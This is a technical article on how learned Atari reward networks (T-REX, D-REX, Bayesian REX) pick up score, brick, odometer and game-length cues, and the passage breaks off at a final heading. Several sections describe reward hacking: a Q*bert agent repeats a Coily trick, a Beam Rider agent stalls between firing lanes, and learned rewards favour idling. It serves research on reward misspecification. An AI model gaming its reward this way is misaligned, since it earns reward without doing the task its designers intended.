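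A saliency map shows where a network is sensitive, but not what it does with the information. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims that researchers had made about game-playing networks using such maps, and found further experimental evidence for only three. They also tested a trained player in Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, where the displayed score was often as salient to the player as its own character. They altered the displayed score in four ways, including freezing it, making it count down and replacing it with random numbers. Each change affected how many points the player earned, usually because it died early, but the maps hardly changed.

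Michaud and colleagues therefore used maps to suggest what a network might be doing and altered inputs to test the suggestion.

### When the display updates

In Breakout, the ball was the most consistently salient region. This makes sense because a point follows when the ball is close to the bricks and moving towards them, not when it is far away. In Seaquest, the network's output depended most consistently on the score display, which surprised Michaud and colleagues because Seaquest also has visible events that bring points.

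Both games show a score, so its presence alone can't explain the difference. In Seaquest, the display changes in the same step as the reward, while in Breakout it changes one step later. The table follows one point in each game and lists the four pictures in each stack from oldest to newest.

| Observation | Correct reward | Score shown in Seaquest's four pictures | Score shown in Breakout's four pictures |
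|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the point | 0 | old, old, old, old | old, old, old, old |
| When the point is scored | 1 | old, old, old, new | old, old, old, old |
| One step later | 0 | old, old, new, new | old, old, old, new |
| Two steps later | 0 | old, new, new, new | old, old, new, new |

In Seaquest, outputting 1 whenever the score differs between the two latest images always gives the correct reward. In Breakout, the same rule would be wrong twice for every point, outputting 0 when the player scores and 1 a step later, when the correct reward is 0. Regression penalises both errors, so the Breakout network had to use a different cue.

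The delay is only about a fifteenth of a second for a step of four game frames. A person watching Breakout would see the score rise as the ball hits the brick, and would have little reason to expect the two games to give a network such different information.

### Removing the score from the screen

Michaud and colleagues then removed the score and ran the same networks again without retraining them. The Breakout network still output 0 or 1 at the right times, but the Seaquest network's output became much noisier.

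This is stronger evidence than the maps because the researchers changed the suspected cue and observed the effect on the predictions. It confirms that the Seaquest network relied on the score and that the Breakout network could make its predictions without it.

The noise also suggests that the Seaquest network used more than the score. If its output had depended only on the score area, and that area had stayed one colour after the removal, the output would have been constant. It kept varying, so something in the playfield must also have affected it. Michaud and colleagues do not discuss this, and it is unclear whether the network had learned anything useful about the playfield or was just reacting to moving objects.

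### Players trained with and without the score

The researchers next trained players with PPO for 10 million steps on each reward. All the learned rewards came from networks trained with the score visible. The table shows each player's true return, and the last column is the learned-reward player's return divided by the true-reward player's.

| Game | Score on screen | Player trained on the true reward | Player trained on the learned reward | Ratio of learned to true |
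|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Visible | 360.3 | 141.9 | 0.39 |
| Breakout | Removed | 258.5 | 90.1 | 0.35 |
| Seaquest | Visible | 1,746 | 712 | 0.41 |
| Seaquest | Removed | 934 | 540 | 0.58 |

Without the score on screen, the Seaquest player trained on the learned reward earned 24 per cent less, and the player trained on the true reward earned 47 per cent less. The true reward came directly from the game, so removing the score could not have made it less accurate. The learned-reward player's loss therefore need not be due to its noisy reward network. That player scored 540 points, whereas a 47 per cent loss would have left it with about 381.

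Breakout also shows a fall that the reward network's predictions don't explain. The predictions held up when the score was hidden, but the player trained on them earned 37 per cent less, while the player trained on the true reward earned 28 per cent less.

Removing the score hid it from the players as well as the reward networks. The Amidar experiment shows that a player can come to depend on the score, but Atrey and colleagues altered the score after training, whereas these players trained without it and could learn other cues. Chance may explain much of the difference. The table gives one return per condition, without the spread or the number of training runs, and two PPO runs on the same reward can end with quite different scores. For the same reason, the rise in Seaquest's ratio from 0.41 to 0.58 is not good evidence that the learned reward became more useful without the score.

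With the score visible, the Seaquest network had an almost perfect cue, yet its player earned only 41 per cent as much as the true-reward player. One possible explanation for the low ratios is that the networks were trained only on expert play, and a new player's clumsy early play may look different. Michaud and colleagues did not test this.

They also did not train a reward network with the score covered, so their results don't show whether doing so leads to a better player. Researchers can make that comparison with the *Suite of Environments for Algorithms that Learn Specifications*, or seals, which includes a wrapper that masks chosen rectangles of the screen, such as those showing the score or the number of enemy ships.

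### Why different predictions can lead to the same behaviour

Michaud and colleagues concluded that a large change in predicted reward does not necessarily change the best policy. A player chooses between actions by comparing the total rewards they lead to, so a change matters only if it alters how the actions rank. Multiplying every reward by 100 leaves the best choice the same. If one option earns 1.00 and another 0.99, swapping the two rewards changes each prediction by only 0.01 but reverses the best choice.

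A less obvious case is potential shaping, which adds a term to the reward at every step:

$$R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Here $s$ and $s'$ are the states before and after action $a$, $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards, and $\Phi$ is any function that assigns a number to a state. Over a game of $T$ steps, the added terms come to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

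The value of $\Phi$ at every state between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels out. If $\Phi$ is zero when the game ends, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The player can't influence where the game starts, so the best policy is the same even though the rewards may differ at every step.

A small example from the paper shows a similar gap in a trained network. On an 11 by 11 grid, a player earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal block, which appeared at random in the top left or bottom right corner. The player hid the block from view on reaching it. Maps suggested that the reward network had learned to output 0 if a goal was visible after the move and 1 otherwise. When Michaud and colleagues tested this by deleting the goal from the picture, the network output a value close to 1 even though the player had not reached the goal.

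They then used the same network in a grid with goals in both corners. Its predictions were now far from the true reward, at about 0 when the player reached a goal and slightly below 0 otherwise. But reaching a goal still earned more, and a player trained on these predictions did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. If the grid also contained an object that deleted all the goals, however, the network would reward the player for going to that object, and the player would earn no true reward.

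The noisy Seaquest predictions may have been usable for a similar reason. Michaud and colleagues describe the player as better than random. If scoring still raised the predicted reward on average, and the noise didn't favour any particular action, a player could still learn to score. They measured the noise and the players' returns but did not test this explanation.

An occlusion map can therefore show that a reward network depends on the score, but not how much worse a player will do without it. Michaud and colleagues also warn that their methods may miss faults and create a false sense of security.

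Later work has tried to make such inspections more informative. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) convert a learned reward into a simpler but equivalent one before visualising it. They found the simplified rewards were often much easier to understand. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) also explains reward networks after training, because building them in a more readable form, such as a decision tree, can make them perform worse.

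### Would a delayed score protect T-REX?

A visible score that lags behind the reward, as in Breakout, is probably harmless only for networks trained on the reward at each step. T-REX compares total predicted reward over snippets of 50 to 100 observations, and a one-step delay hardly changes a total of that length. Michaud and colleagues did not test training on rankings, so this argument is based on arithmetic rather than an experiment.

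Take a network that outputs 0.02 times the score on the display. Let $c_t$ be the true score at step $t$, and suppose the display shows $c_{t-1}$. Over 50 observations starting at step $k$, the predicted total is

$$0.02 \sum_{t=k}^{k+49} c_{t-1} = 0.02 \sum_{t=k}^{k+49} c_t - 0.02\,(c_{k+49} - c_{k-1}).$$

The delay therefore lowers the total by 0.02 for each point scored during the snippet. In the invented game from earlier, the better player scores an eleventh point at step 660. For a snippet covering steps 615 to 664, the better game's total is 10.10 without the delay and 10.08 with it. The worse game's total is 4 either way, so the network still gives the correct order a probability of about 0.998.

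A network that detects changes in the score would also be almost unaffected. Each reward would arrive one step late, but it would still count towards the same snippet unless the player scored in the last observation. That happens to about one point in 50 for the shortest snippets and one in 100 for the longest. An equally rare error occurs at the start, when a point scored just before the snippet shows up inside it. With clips of about 25 observations, as in the study by Christiano and colleagues, each error would still affect only about one point in 25.

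So a ranking network could use Breakout's score even though the regression network did not. It is less certain that it would, because the digits are small and the missing bricks give similar information in a form that may be easier for a convolutional network to detect.

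## What masked reward networks attend to in Enduro, Breakout, Q*bert and Space Invaders

With the score and lives covered, a reward network has to rely on other signs of a better game. Brown and colleagues published heat maps that give some idea of what their T-REX networks used. In Breakout, the network's output depended mostly on the bricks, which can serve as a progress cue. In Enduro, it depended partly on an odometer that the mask had left visible. In Beam Rider and Seaquest, the maps highlight enemies and shots, which matter for playing well. Brown and colleagues thought the maps suggested that their networks were learning relevant features of the reward. This is plausible, but a feature that is relevant to the game can also work as a counter.

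### How the maps work

To make a map, the program takes one observation and paints a square of 3 by 3 pixels onto one of its four frames, using the game's background colour. It then runs the reward network again and records how much the output changed. It repeats this for every position of the square in every frame. A frame of 84 by 84 pixels has 82 × 82 positions, so one observation takes 26,896 runs. The value for pixel $p$ in frame $k$ is the sum of the absolute changes from all the squares that cover it:

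$$H_k(p) = \sum_{q \ni p} \left|\hat{r}_\theta(s) - \hat{r}_\theta(s_{k,q})\right|.$$

Here $s$ is the original observation, and $s_{k,q}$ is the same observation with square $q$ painted over in frame $k$. Brown and colleagues call these occlusion maps "attention maps".

Taking the absolute value discards the sign, so a map can't show whether an object raises or lowers the reward. Painting background colour onto empty background changes nothing, so a map can highlight a brick but not the gap where a brick used to be. A small square also can't isolate a cue spread across the whole screen, such as overall brightness.

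For each game, Brown and colleagues drew maps for the two observations with the highest and lowest predicted reward in a set of recorded playthroughs. The set included playthroughs much better than the demonstrations.

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) includes similar maps for a related method, Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation (D-REX). D-REX trains a program to imitate the demonstrator, has that program play with different shares of random actions, and ranks the resulting games by how random the play was, so nobody has to rank them by hand. A reward network then learns from this ranking as in T-REX, with the same parts of the screen masked.

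### Enduro: the visible odometer

In Enduro, the network predicted the highest reward for an observation of the player's car passing another car. It responded mainly to the player's car and the sides of the road, and less to the other car and the odometer. It predicted the lowest reward for an observation of the player falling behind, where it responded to the other cars, the odometer and the player's car.

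The goal in Enduro is to overtake other cars, so the cars are relevant to good play. The sides of the road may help the network judge speed or steering. The odometer only counts the distance already driven, which doesn't show how well the player is driving now. D-REX's Enduro network learned from different recordings but also responded to the dashboard. Brown and colleagues call the display a speedometer in the D-REX paper, but it is probably the same odometer, since the mask covered the same half of the dashboard.

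The odometer would be especially useful to T-REX in Enduro because the network trained on whole games. Whenever the better driver had also driven further, the network could rank the pair correctly by giving more reward for higher odometer readings. This might not do much harm, since a player can only raise the reading by driving, and a fast car tends to pass others. But a network that responded to the total reading would keep rewarding a stationary car for distance it had already covered, while one that responded to changes in the last digits would reward speed.

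*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* reports a test that provides limited evidence. People drove in four styles, with 3,325 steps per style, and Bayesian REX predicted a return for each.

| Driving style | True return | Predicted return |
|---|---|---|
| Plays well | 177 | 246.7 |
| Alternately passes cars and lets them pass | 44 | 230.0 |
| Stays beside the last car | 0 | 190.8 |
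| Rams other cars at speed | 0 | 148.4 |

The predicted returns are in the right order, and elapsed time can't explain this because all four games were equally long. But the driver who kept slowing down earned only a quarter of the good driver's points and still got 93 per cent of the good driver's predicted return. A reward for distance or for being near other cars could produce such a small gap. The results don't include the odometer readings. Bayesian REX also builds its network differently from T-REX, with extra training tasks such as predicting the time between two observations.

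Changing the odometer's digits but not the road would be a more direct test. If a higher number raised the predicted reward for a car falling behind, the network would be using the odometer.

A visible counter helps a network only if it agrees with the labels. When T-REX learned Enduro from the crowd workers' rankings, which were little better than guesses, the player averaged 0.03 points, compared with 586.8 when it learned from the correct ranking.

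### Breakout: the missing bricks

In Breakout, the network predicted the highest reward for an observation with many bricks gone and the ball heading toward another. It responded mostly to the remaining bricks and somewhat to the ball and paddle. It predicted the lowest reward for an untouched wall, where its response was concentrated on the bottom layers. The D-REX network also responded mostly to the remaining bricks and predicted its lowest reward for an untouched wall.

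A network that rewards missing bricks would produce maps like these. Painting black over part of a brick makes slightly more of the wall look missing, so masking any remaining brick would change the output. The bottom layers would matter most because none of the demonstrations reached the top layers, according to *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*.

The maps would be more informative if they kept the sign of the change in predicted reward. If painting over a brick raised the predicted reward, the network was probably rewarding gaps. If it lowered the prediction, the network may have been responding to something else, such as a brick in the path of the ball.

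The Breakout network that Michaud and colleagues trained responded most consistently to the ball, possibly because its labels differed from those used in T-REX. A T-REX network has to predict which of two games was better, not when the player scores, and the state of the wall is more useful for that than the position of the ball. This fits the earlier arithmetic, which showed that a cue that accumulates predicts rankings better than one that appears only at the moment of scoring.

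The two studies also made their maps differently, one by blurring parts of the image and the other by covering them with black squares. Blurring part of a solid row of bricks barely changes how it looks, while a black square removes a piece of it. Some of the difference in results may therefore come from how the maps were made rather than from the networks.

Bayesian REX gives mixed evidence on whether such a network counts missing bricks. Its predicted return per 1,000 steps works out at about 5.9 for a player that never released the ball, and 7.4, 10.4, 12.5 and 13.6 for four players of increasing skill. A network that counted missing bricks would show this pattern, but so would one that rewarded hits, because the better players also scored more often. A fifth player averaged 401 points, so it removed far more of the wall than the others, yet its predicted return was only about 11.2 per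 1,000 steps. A fixed reward for each missing brick would have given it much more. The network may have counted only the lower layers or relied on something else.

### Why a mask can't remove the missing bricks

A mask works on the score because the counter stays in one place and the rest of the game doesn't depend on it. The bricks in Breakout are also in a fixed area, so a mask could cover the whole wall. But it would also hide the ball there, so the reward network's input would no longer show the ball hitting bricks, which is the skill, along with the missing bricks that indicate progress.

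Covering only the gaps would not help either, because a mask in the background colour would leave them looking the same and a mask in any other colour would mark where they were. Painting bricks over the gaps would hide past hits, but the ball would then appear to pass through solid wall. It would also require tracking the bricks in every frame, which a fixed mask doesn't do.

As a reward, a count of missing bricks has an advantage over the crude score readings discussed earlier because it rises with every brick broken, whereas digit counting has long stretches in which a hit adds nothing. This could explain how a network that attends mostly to bricks trained a player to average 221.3 points, almost seven times the best demonstration.

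When a player clears the wall in Breakout, the game supplies a new one, which looks like the observation with the lowest predicted reward. A network that rewarded gaps would therefore lower the reward just after the player cleared the wall, and the player could learn to leave the last brick alone. None of the published results test this.

### Q*bert: a new set of colours

In Q*bert, the network predicted the highest reward for an observation from the second level, where the stairs change from yellow to blue. It responded to various stairs, but Brown and colleagues could not find a clear meaning in the pattern. They found the observation with the lowest predicted reward even harder to interpret. The D-REX map for Q*bert was equally unclear.

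The second level's colours are a progress cue, showing that the player has finished the first level, and they stay on the screen whether or not the player does anything useful afterwards. But changing the stairs' colours is also the goal within a level, and it earns the player points. The maps don't show which of these two uses of colour the network has learned. A network that responded to the overall shade of the stairs would probably show a weak response spread over many of them, since each square covers only a small part of the cue. This might be why the maps look uninformative, although nobody has checked.

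Recolouring the screen would help tell the two apart. Researchers could take an observation from the start of the second level, before the player has changed any stairs, and give it the first level's colours. A large fall in predicted reward would show that the network was rewarding arrival on the second level.

In Q*bert, the T-REX player averaged 32,345.8 points, against 800 for the best demonstration, but this is poor evidence that the network modelled the game well. The network's predicted returns matched the true returns badly. Brown and colleagues found that the player had learned to score repeatedly by making an enemy called Coily jump off the edge, a trick that appeared in none of the demonstrations.

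The player scored even higher with less accurate rankings, averaging 66,082 points with the crowd workers' labels, which were right for 75.9 per cent of pairs. Once a player has found a trick it can repeat, its score depends mostly on how often it does so, and the reward only has to avoid discouraging the trick.

### Space Invaders: a screen without aliens

In Space Invaders, the network predicted the highest reward for an observation with no aliens left and the protective barriers intact. No demonstration had cleared the screen, so this situation was outside the training data. The network responded to the barriers but not to the player's ship. It predicted the lowest reward for the start of the game, when every alien was alive. There it responded to the aliens and barriers, most strongly to those nearest the ship.

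The network could produce the first result without having learned the aim of the game. If it subtracts a little reward for each visible alien, a screen with no aliens gets the highest value, whether or not the network has seen one before. Missing aliens would then be a progress cue, like missing bricks. The cue agrees with the aim here because a player has to shoot aliens to make them disappear.

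When the next wave arrives in Space Invaders, the full set of new aliens looks like the start of the game, although the player is doing well. Comparing the predicted reward at the start of the first and second waves would show whether the network can distinguish them.

The response to the barriers is harder to explain. Barriers protect the ship, so intact ones are useful to the player. Shots also wear them down, so their condition could show how long the wave has lasted. The cleared screen had no aliens left to paint over, so the barriers were among the few objects that could show up on the map. Their prominence there doesn't mean that the network usually relied on them more than on the aliens.

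Ignoring the ship isn't necessarily a fault, because the network has to estimate how well the game is going, and the player can learn where to move on its own. The D-REX map did show some response to the ship, though less than to the barriers and aliens.

### Beam Rider and Seaquest: enemies and shots

The maps that best support Brown and colleagues come from two games in which the mask covered several extra displays. In Beam Rider, the network predicted the highest reward for an observation of the player destroying an enemy ship, where it responded to the approaching enemies and the shot. It predicted the lowest reward for an observation of an enemy shot destroying the player's ship. The mask covered the life counter, so the network must have distinguished these events by what happened on the playfield.

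People also played Beam Rider in four ways to test Bayesian REX, for 1,000 steps each. A good game scored 1,092 points and got a predicted return of 12.4. A bad but genuine attempt got 10.7. A player who only pretended to play, moving and firing while trying not to hit anything, scored 176 points and got 8.4. A player who sought out enemy bullets and shot nothing got 6.6. The predicted returns follow the same order as the true scores, so this network wasn't simply rewarding movement, firing or elapsed time. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* takes this as evidence that it rewarded destroying enemies and avoiding their shots.

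In Seaquest, the T-REX network gave its highest reward to a submarine in a fairly safe area and its lowest to one that an enemy was about to hit. The network responded to both the submarine and nearby enemies. In the D-REX version, the lowest reward came one frame before a shark destroyed the submarine. A low reward before the collision can teach a player to dodge sooner than a penalty after it.

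These cues capture only part of good play. A network that gives its highest reward to a quiet stretch of water could encourage a player to avoid the enemies it is supposed to shoot. The T-REX player scored only about 25 per cent more than the best demonstration.

### What the scores add

The table compares the T-REX results with a control from the D-REX paper, in which Brown and colleagues trained players on a reward of 1 at every step, regardless of what was on the screen. Each T-REX figure is an average over 30 games for the best of three training runs.

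| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX player | Player paid 1 per step | Did the T-REX reward track true return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,335.7 | 5,583.5 | Yes |
| Breakout | 32 | 221.3 | 68.9 | Yes |
| Enduro | 84 | 586.8 | 0 | Yes |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,345.8 | 17,073.8 | Poorly |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747.3 | 1 | Yes |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,032.5 | 624 | Yes |

In Enduro and Seaquest, a player can prolong the game by doing nothing, so players trained on the constant reward learned almost nothing. The T-REX networks for these two games must therefore have supplied useful information. The Breakout and Space Invaders networks probably did too, since their players beat the control by a wide margin.

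In Beam Rider the control did better than T-REX, even though the T-REX network had one of the most convincing maps. The comparison is rough because the results come from separate papers, but both papers used the same training algorithm for 50 million frames. In Q*bert the control reached about 20 times the score of the best demonstration. A high score in either game therefore shows little about what the reward network learned.

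The match between predicted and true returns also doesn't show whether the networks read the score. Brown and colleagues found accurate extrapolation in the five games marked "Yes", and weaker results in Q*bert, Pong and Hero. They rescaled the predicted returns to the range of the true ones, so the match reflects the shape of the relationship, not its size. A network would do well on this test whether it counted missing bricks or read the score.

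### How far the maps can be trusted

Brown and colleagues chose only two observations per game, selected for their extreme predictions. Greydanus and colleagues instead made videos, covering three episodes of 2,000 frames each for their strong players. At one moment, their Breakout player showed little response to the wall. Twenty frames later, the part of the network that estimates future reward was responding to the far left of the wall, and it continued to do so for the next 70 frames. Two maps of the same network can therefore differ considerably. This network chose actions as well as estimating rewards, so its behaviour may not carry over to T-REX.

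In one of Atrey and colleagues' Breakout maps, a player responded strongly to a tunnel through the bricks, which suggested that it had learned to aim at tunnels. To test this, they moved the whole pattern of bricks sideways, expecting the response to move with the tunnel. Instead, it weakened when the bricks moved left and grew when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original response. Because the response depended on where the tunnel was, the map alone could not show that the player recognised tunnels.

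A T-REX network might likewise respond to bricks in certain places rather than to the total number of bricks. Atrey and colleagues worked with Toybox, a rebuilt set of Atari games whose state researchers can change directly. Researchers could use it to remove bricks one at a time while keeping the ball and paddle still, which would measure how much the network's predicted reward depends on past hits. They could then move the ball while keeping the wall fixed, to measure how much the reward depends on current play.

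*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* still describes saliency maps as mainly an exploratory tool in research on game-playing programs. Used that way, the T-REX maps make it unlikely that the Beam Rider and Seaquest networks ignored the playfield, and they identify the odometer and the bricks as the first things to test.

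## Longer games in Pong: survival and elapsed time as cues

Masking part of the screen doesn't hide how long a game lasts. In Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth until one has 21 points, and a player's result is its points minus the opponent's. Brown and colleagues found that their T-REX reward for Pong had overfitted to the weak demonstrations and favoured longer games without a clear win or loss. The agent trained on this reward averaged −2.0, which beat the best demonstration's −6, but it still lost more points than it won. Ibarz and colleagues' agent, which had better demonstrations and 3,400 comparisons, reached 19.

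### Why weak Pong games could favour length

Brown and colleagues don't explain how the preference arose, but it may come from Pong's scoring. A game that ends with a margin of $m$ contains $42 - |m|$ points, so a 21–0 defeat takes 21 points, a defeat by 6 takes 36, and a game decided by 2 takes 40. All 12 demonstrations were defeats, with an average score of −15.6 and a best of −6. Among defeats, a better result always means more points played and probably a longer game. Among victories, the relationship reverses, and a 21–0 victory takes as few points as a 21–0 defeat. No demonstration showed this, so a reward that had linked length to quality would favour close games over easy wins.

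It is less clear how the network could detect length. With the score masked, Pong has no bricks or other progress cues, and an early rally looks much like a late one. One possible cue is the ball's brief disappearance after each point. Weak players lose points quickly, so their snippets contain more of these gaps. A network that gave a small reward whenever the ball was in play would rank many pairs correctly and also reward long rallies. Brown and colleagues' maps fit this account, since the network responded mainly to the ball and somewhat to the paddles. But a network that had learned to recognise good shots would respond to the same objects.

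The T-REX player's score of 0 in Hero isn't evidence of a similar cue. Brown and colleagues attribute it to poor extrapolation and the game's complexity. The network gave its lowest reward to an observation of the player blowing itself up instead of a wall, which is sensible to penalise. Brown and colleagues found the observation with the highest reward difficult to interpret. GAIL, an established method for imitating a demonstrator, also scored 0, so Hero may have been too hard to learn from these recordings.

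### How the training procedure rewards survival

T-REX's sampling rule, which starts the better game's snippet no earlier than the worse game's, favours any output that grows with time. If both games last 1,000 steps, the two snippets start about 250 steps apart on average. If the better game lasts 3,000 steps instead, the average gap is about 1,250. If the network's output rises by only 0.001 per step, two snippets of 50 observations that start 250 steps apart have totals that differ by 12.5, which makes the predicted ranking almost certain. A player trained on such a reward has a reason to stay alive, because later steps give more reward and a new game returns the reward to its lowest level.

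The second source of a survival motive is the sigmoid that T-REX applies before the reward reaches the player:

$$\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}.$$

The reward model's output is always above 0, so every step adds reward until the episode ends. Without discounting, a dull game of 3,000 steps at 0.5 per step totals 1,500, while a good game of 1,000 steps at 0.9 per step totals 900. The good game would have to last at least 1,667 steps to match that total.

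Discounting changes the result. With a discount of $\gamma$ per step, a constant reward $r$ over $T$ steps is worth

$$r \, \frac{1 - \gamma^T}{1 - \gamma}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$, a common choice for Atari, the dull game is worth about 50 and the good one about 90. Surviving is still worth more when death is close. If the higher-reward play ended the game after 50 steps, it would be worth only about 36. The two options are equal if death comes after about 80 steps, or a little over five seconds of play. A player with this discount therefore has a strong reason to dodge the next bullet, but almost none to prolong a Pong game that will end several minutes later. This makes the sigmoid alone an unlikely explanation for the long Pong games. A reward for keeping the ball in play would explain them better, since the player would receive it immediately.

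Adding the same constant to every output leaves T-REX's loss unchanged but changes the values the sigmoid produces, so the strength of the survival motive also depends on that constant. The three hypothetical networks below fit the rankings equally well.

| Output for a poor and a good position | Reward after the sigmoid | Good position's reward divided by the poor one's |
|---|---|---|
| −5 and −4 | 0.007 and 0.018 | 2.7 |
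| 0 and 1 | 0.50 and 0.73 | 1.5 |
| 5 and 6 | 0.993 and 0.998 | 1.004 |

The third network gives the player a reward of almost 1 per step whatever it does, so the reward is close to a pure bonus for staying alive. Brown and colleagues don't report the range of their networks' outputs.

### A control that pays only for survival

To check whether D-REX had learned more than a survival bonus, Brown and colleagues compared it with a control that gave a reward of 1 per step. D-REX did better than the control in every game except Pong.

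The D-REX player averaged −9.5 in Pong, although its demonstrations were much stronger than T-REX's, averaging 3.7 with a best score of 14. A program that copied the demonstrator averaged 8.6. Training on the learned reward therefore worked worse than plain imitation and no better than training on a bonus for staying alive. This doesn't prove the network had learned such a bonus, because a reward can fail in other ways.

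The better results elsewhere could still come from rewards based mostly on survival. For example, a reward of 1 per step plus a small bonus for each hit would beat the control. The control can rule out a pure survival bonus, but it can't measure how much of a learned reward comes from survival.

### Scoring a player that does nothing

Another test is to check how much reward a learned model assigns to a player that never acts. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* did this with Bayesian REX, after finding that game length and true score were highly correlated among partly trained players. In Breakout, for example, four such players lasted 203, 608, 849 and 1,021 steps on average and scored 1.9, 15.8, 27.7 and 41.2 points, so ranking them by game length gives the same order as ranking them by score.

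Bayesian REX computes its reward as a weighted sum of 64 features that a network extracts from the screen:

$$R(s) = w^{\top}\phi(s).$$

Here $\phi(s)$ is the list of features and $w$ is the list of weights, which differs between sampled rewards. Each sampled reward predicts a return for a player, and the researchers report the mean and 5th percentile of these predictions. The percentile serves as a lower bound, since 95 per cent of the sampled rewards predict a higher return. A high mean with a very low bound is a warning that the player may be exploiting the learned reward (reward hacking).

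The table compares the idle player, which scored 0 in every game, with the most trained of the four partly trained players. The last column is the mean divided by the length of the game. Scales differ between games, so only rows for the same game are comparable.

| Game | Player | True score | Steps | Mean predicted return | Lower bound | Mean per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | Partly trained | 2,586.7 | 2,965 | 57.6 | 31.5 | 19.4 |
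| Beam Rider | Idle | 0 | 99,994 | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 1.0 |
| Breakout | Partly trained | 41.2 | 1,021 | 13.9 | 6.2 | 13.6 |
| Breakout | Idle | 0 | 7,000 | 41.2 | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| Enduro | Partly trained | 199.8 | 3,888 | 526.2 | 192.9 | 135.3 |
| Enduro | Idle | 0 | 3,322 | 245.9 | −31.7 | 74.0 |
| Seaquest | Partly trained | 887.6 | 2,265 | 55.8 | 25.3 | 24.6 |
| Seaquest | Idle | 0 | 99,994 | 2,471.6 | 842.5 | 24.7 |
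| Space Invaders | Partly trained | 598.2 | 848 | 150.5 | 63.8 | 177.4 |
| Space Invaders | Idle | 0 | 504 | 18.8 | 3.8 | 37.3 |

In Beam Rider, the idle player survived until the emulator timed out. Its learned reward per step was about a twentieth as large, but its game was 34 times as long, so its mean return was higher. The lower bound of −1,557 was a clear warning, though it corresponds to only −0.016 per step. An idle game shows nearly the same picture throughout, so any disagreement among the sampled rewards about that picture adds up over almost 100,000 steps. The bound therefore measures doubt about an unfamiliar situation and doesn't detect stalling as such.

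The warning was weaker in Breakout. The idle player's bound of 1.0 was below those of three partly trained players but above the weakest one's, at 0.5. There was also a false alarm for a player trained on a Bayesian REX reward, which averaged 401 points, far more than any demonstration, but had a bound of −370.2. The researchers then added one of this strong player's games to the rankings as the best and one of the idle player's as the worst. The strong player's bound rose to 289.1, and the idle player's fell to −13.5.

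The test failed outright in Seaquest, where the idle player had by far the highest mean and the highest bound. Per step, the learned reward was the same for doing nothing as for playing a game that scored nearly 900 points. The reward can't have been constant, because players trained on it scored more than 600 points, whereas the control, trained on a constant reward of 1 per step, scored only 1. It probably distinguished danger from safety, but on average an idle submarine in a safe place received as much reward as one that was fighting. Adding a single ranked recording of 3,000 idle steps lowered the idle player's mean to −321.7.

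Enduro and Space Invaders provide little evidence about game length as a cue, since doing nothing doesn't prolong those games. In both, the idle player's mean learned reward was lower than that of any partly trained player.

### Whole games and equal snippets

Bayesian REX chooses its weights by comparing whole games, which makes length a more direct cue. If the output includes a constant $c$ per step, that constant adds

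$$c \, (T_j - T_i)$$

to the gap between two games of lengths $T_i$ and $T_j$. When better games last longer, a positive $c$ improves the fit. Bayesian REX also excludes any weights that give the worst demonstration a negative return, which pushes the average reward upwards. It doesn't use the sigmoid, because players did better without it, so the idle player's high returns don't come from there.

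A second network in the same study gives the clearest sign of a reward for simply staying alive. It also learned from whole games, but used dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's weights, to obtain many versions of the reward with less computation. In Breakout, its mean predictions were between 51 and 61 per 1,000 steps for all seven players tested, whether they scored 0 points or 401. A player trained on this reward averaged 52.6 points, fewer than the 68.9 averaged by the D-REX control, which received a reward of 1 per step. In Seaquest, the player trained on the dropout reward scored 0.

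Game length can't explain every mistake. In Enduro, the dropout network predicted a return of 1,084.1 for the idle player and 541.7 for the weakest partly trained player, although both games lasted about 3,322 steps.

Five T-REX networks trained on snippets of equal length made the opposite error. In Breakout, their predicted returns for players averaging 389 and 401 points were thousands below their prediction for a player averaging 1.8. Their average output per step was probably negative, so a longer game lowered the predicted return. Training on equal-length snippets doesn't determine whether the outputs are positive or negative. T-REX's accurate extrapolation in Breakout may therefore partly reflect game length. If that network's outputs happened to be positive, the longer games of better players would have raised their predicted returns, whatever the network had learned about bricks.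 The player trained on the five networks still averaged 253.7 points. Its rewards passed through a sigmoid, which makes every step positive, so the sign of the original outputs no longer mattered.

### Earlier results and a player that learned to stall

Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, tested an earlier version of Bayesian REX that took its features directly from T-REX networks. In Breakout, the idle player never released the ball and lasted 99,994 steps. Its mean predicted return was 6,256.2, compared with 21.5 for the best partly trained player, and its lower bound of −134.9 was the lowest of any player. The predicted return averaged about 63 per 1,000 steps for the idle player and 20 for the partly trained player, so game length alone does not explain the difference.

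In Beam Rider, the same bound failed to identify a bad player. A player trained on the mean of the sampled rewards survived 8,228 steps and scored 878.7 points, while a partly trained player survived 2,963 steps and scored 2,618.5. Under the learned reward, the player that survived longer had both the higher mean (97.4 against 20.7) and the higher bound (61.2 against 9.6). Brown and Niekum suggested that the T-REX features might have overfitted to the rankings. They reported an idle player only for Breakout.

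An idle player is an artificial test, but a trained player learned a similar strategy. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* describes a Beam Rider player trained on a reward from an earlier version of the method. It repeatedly pressed left and right to stay between two of the enemies' firing lanes. This kept it alive for a very long time, but it averaged 2.2 points in its first 2,000 steps.

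### Comparing games of equal length

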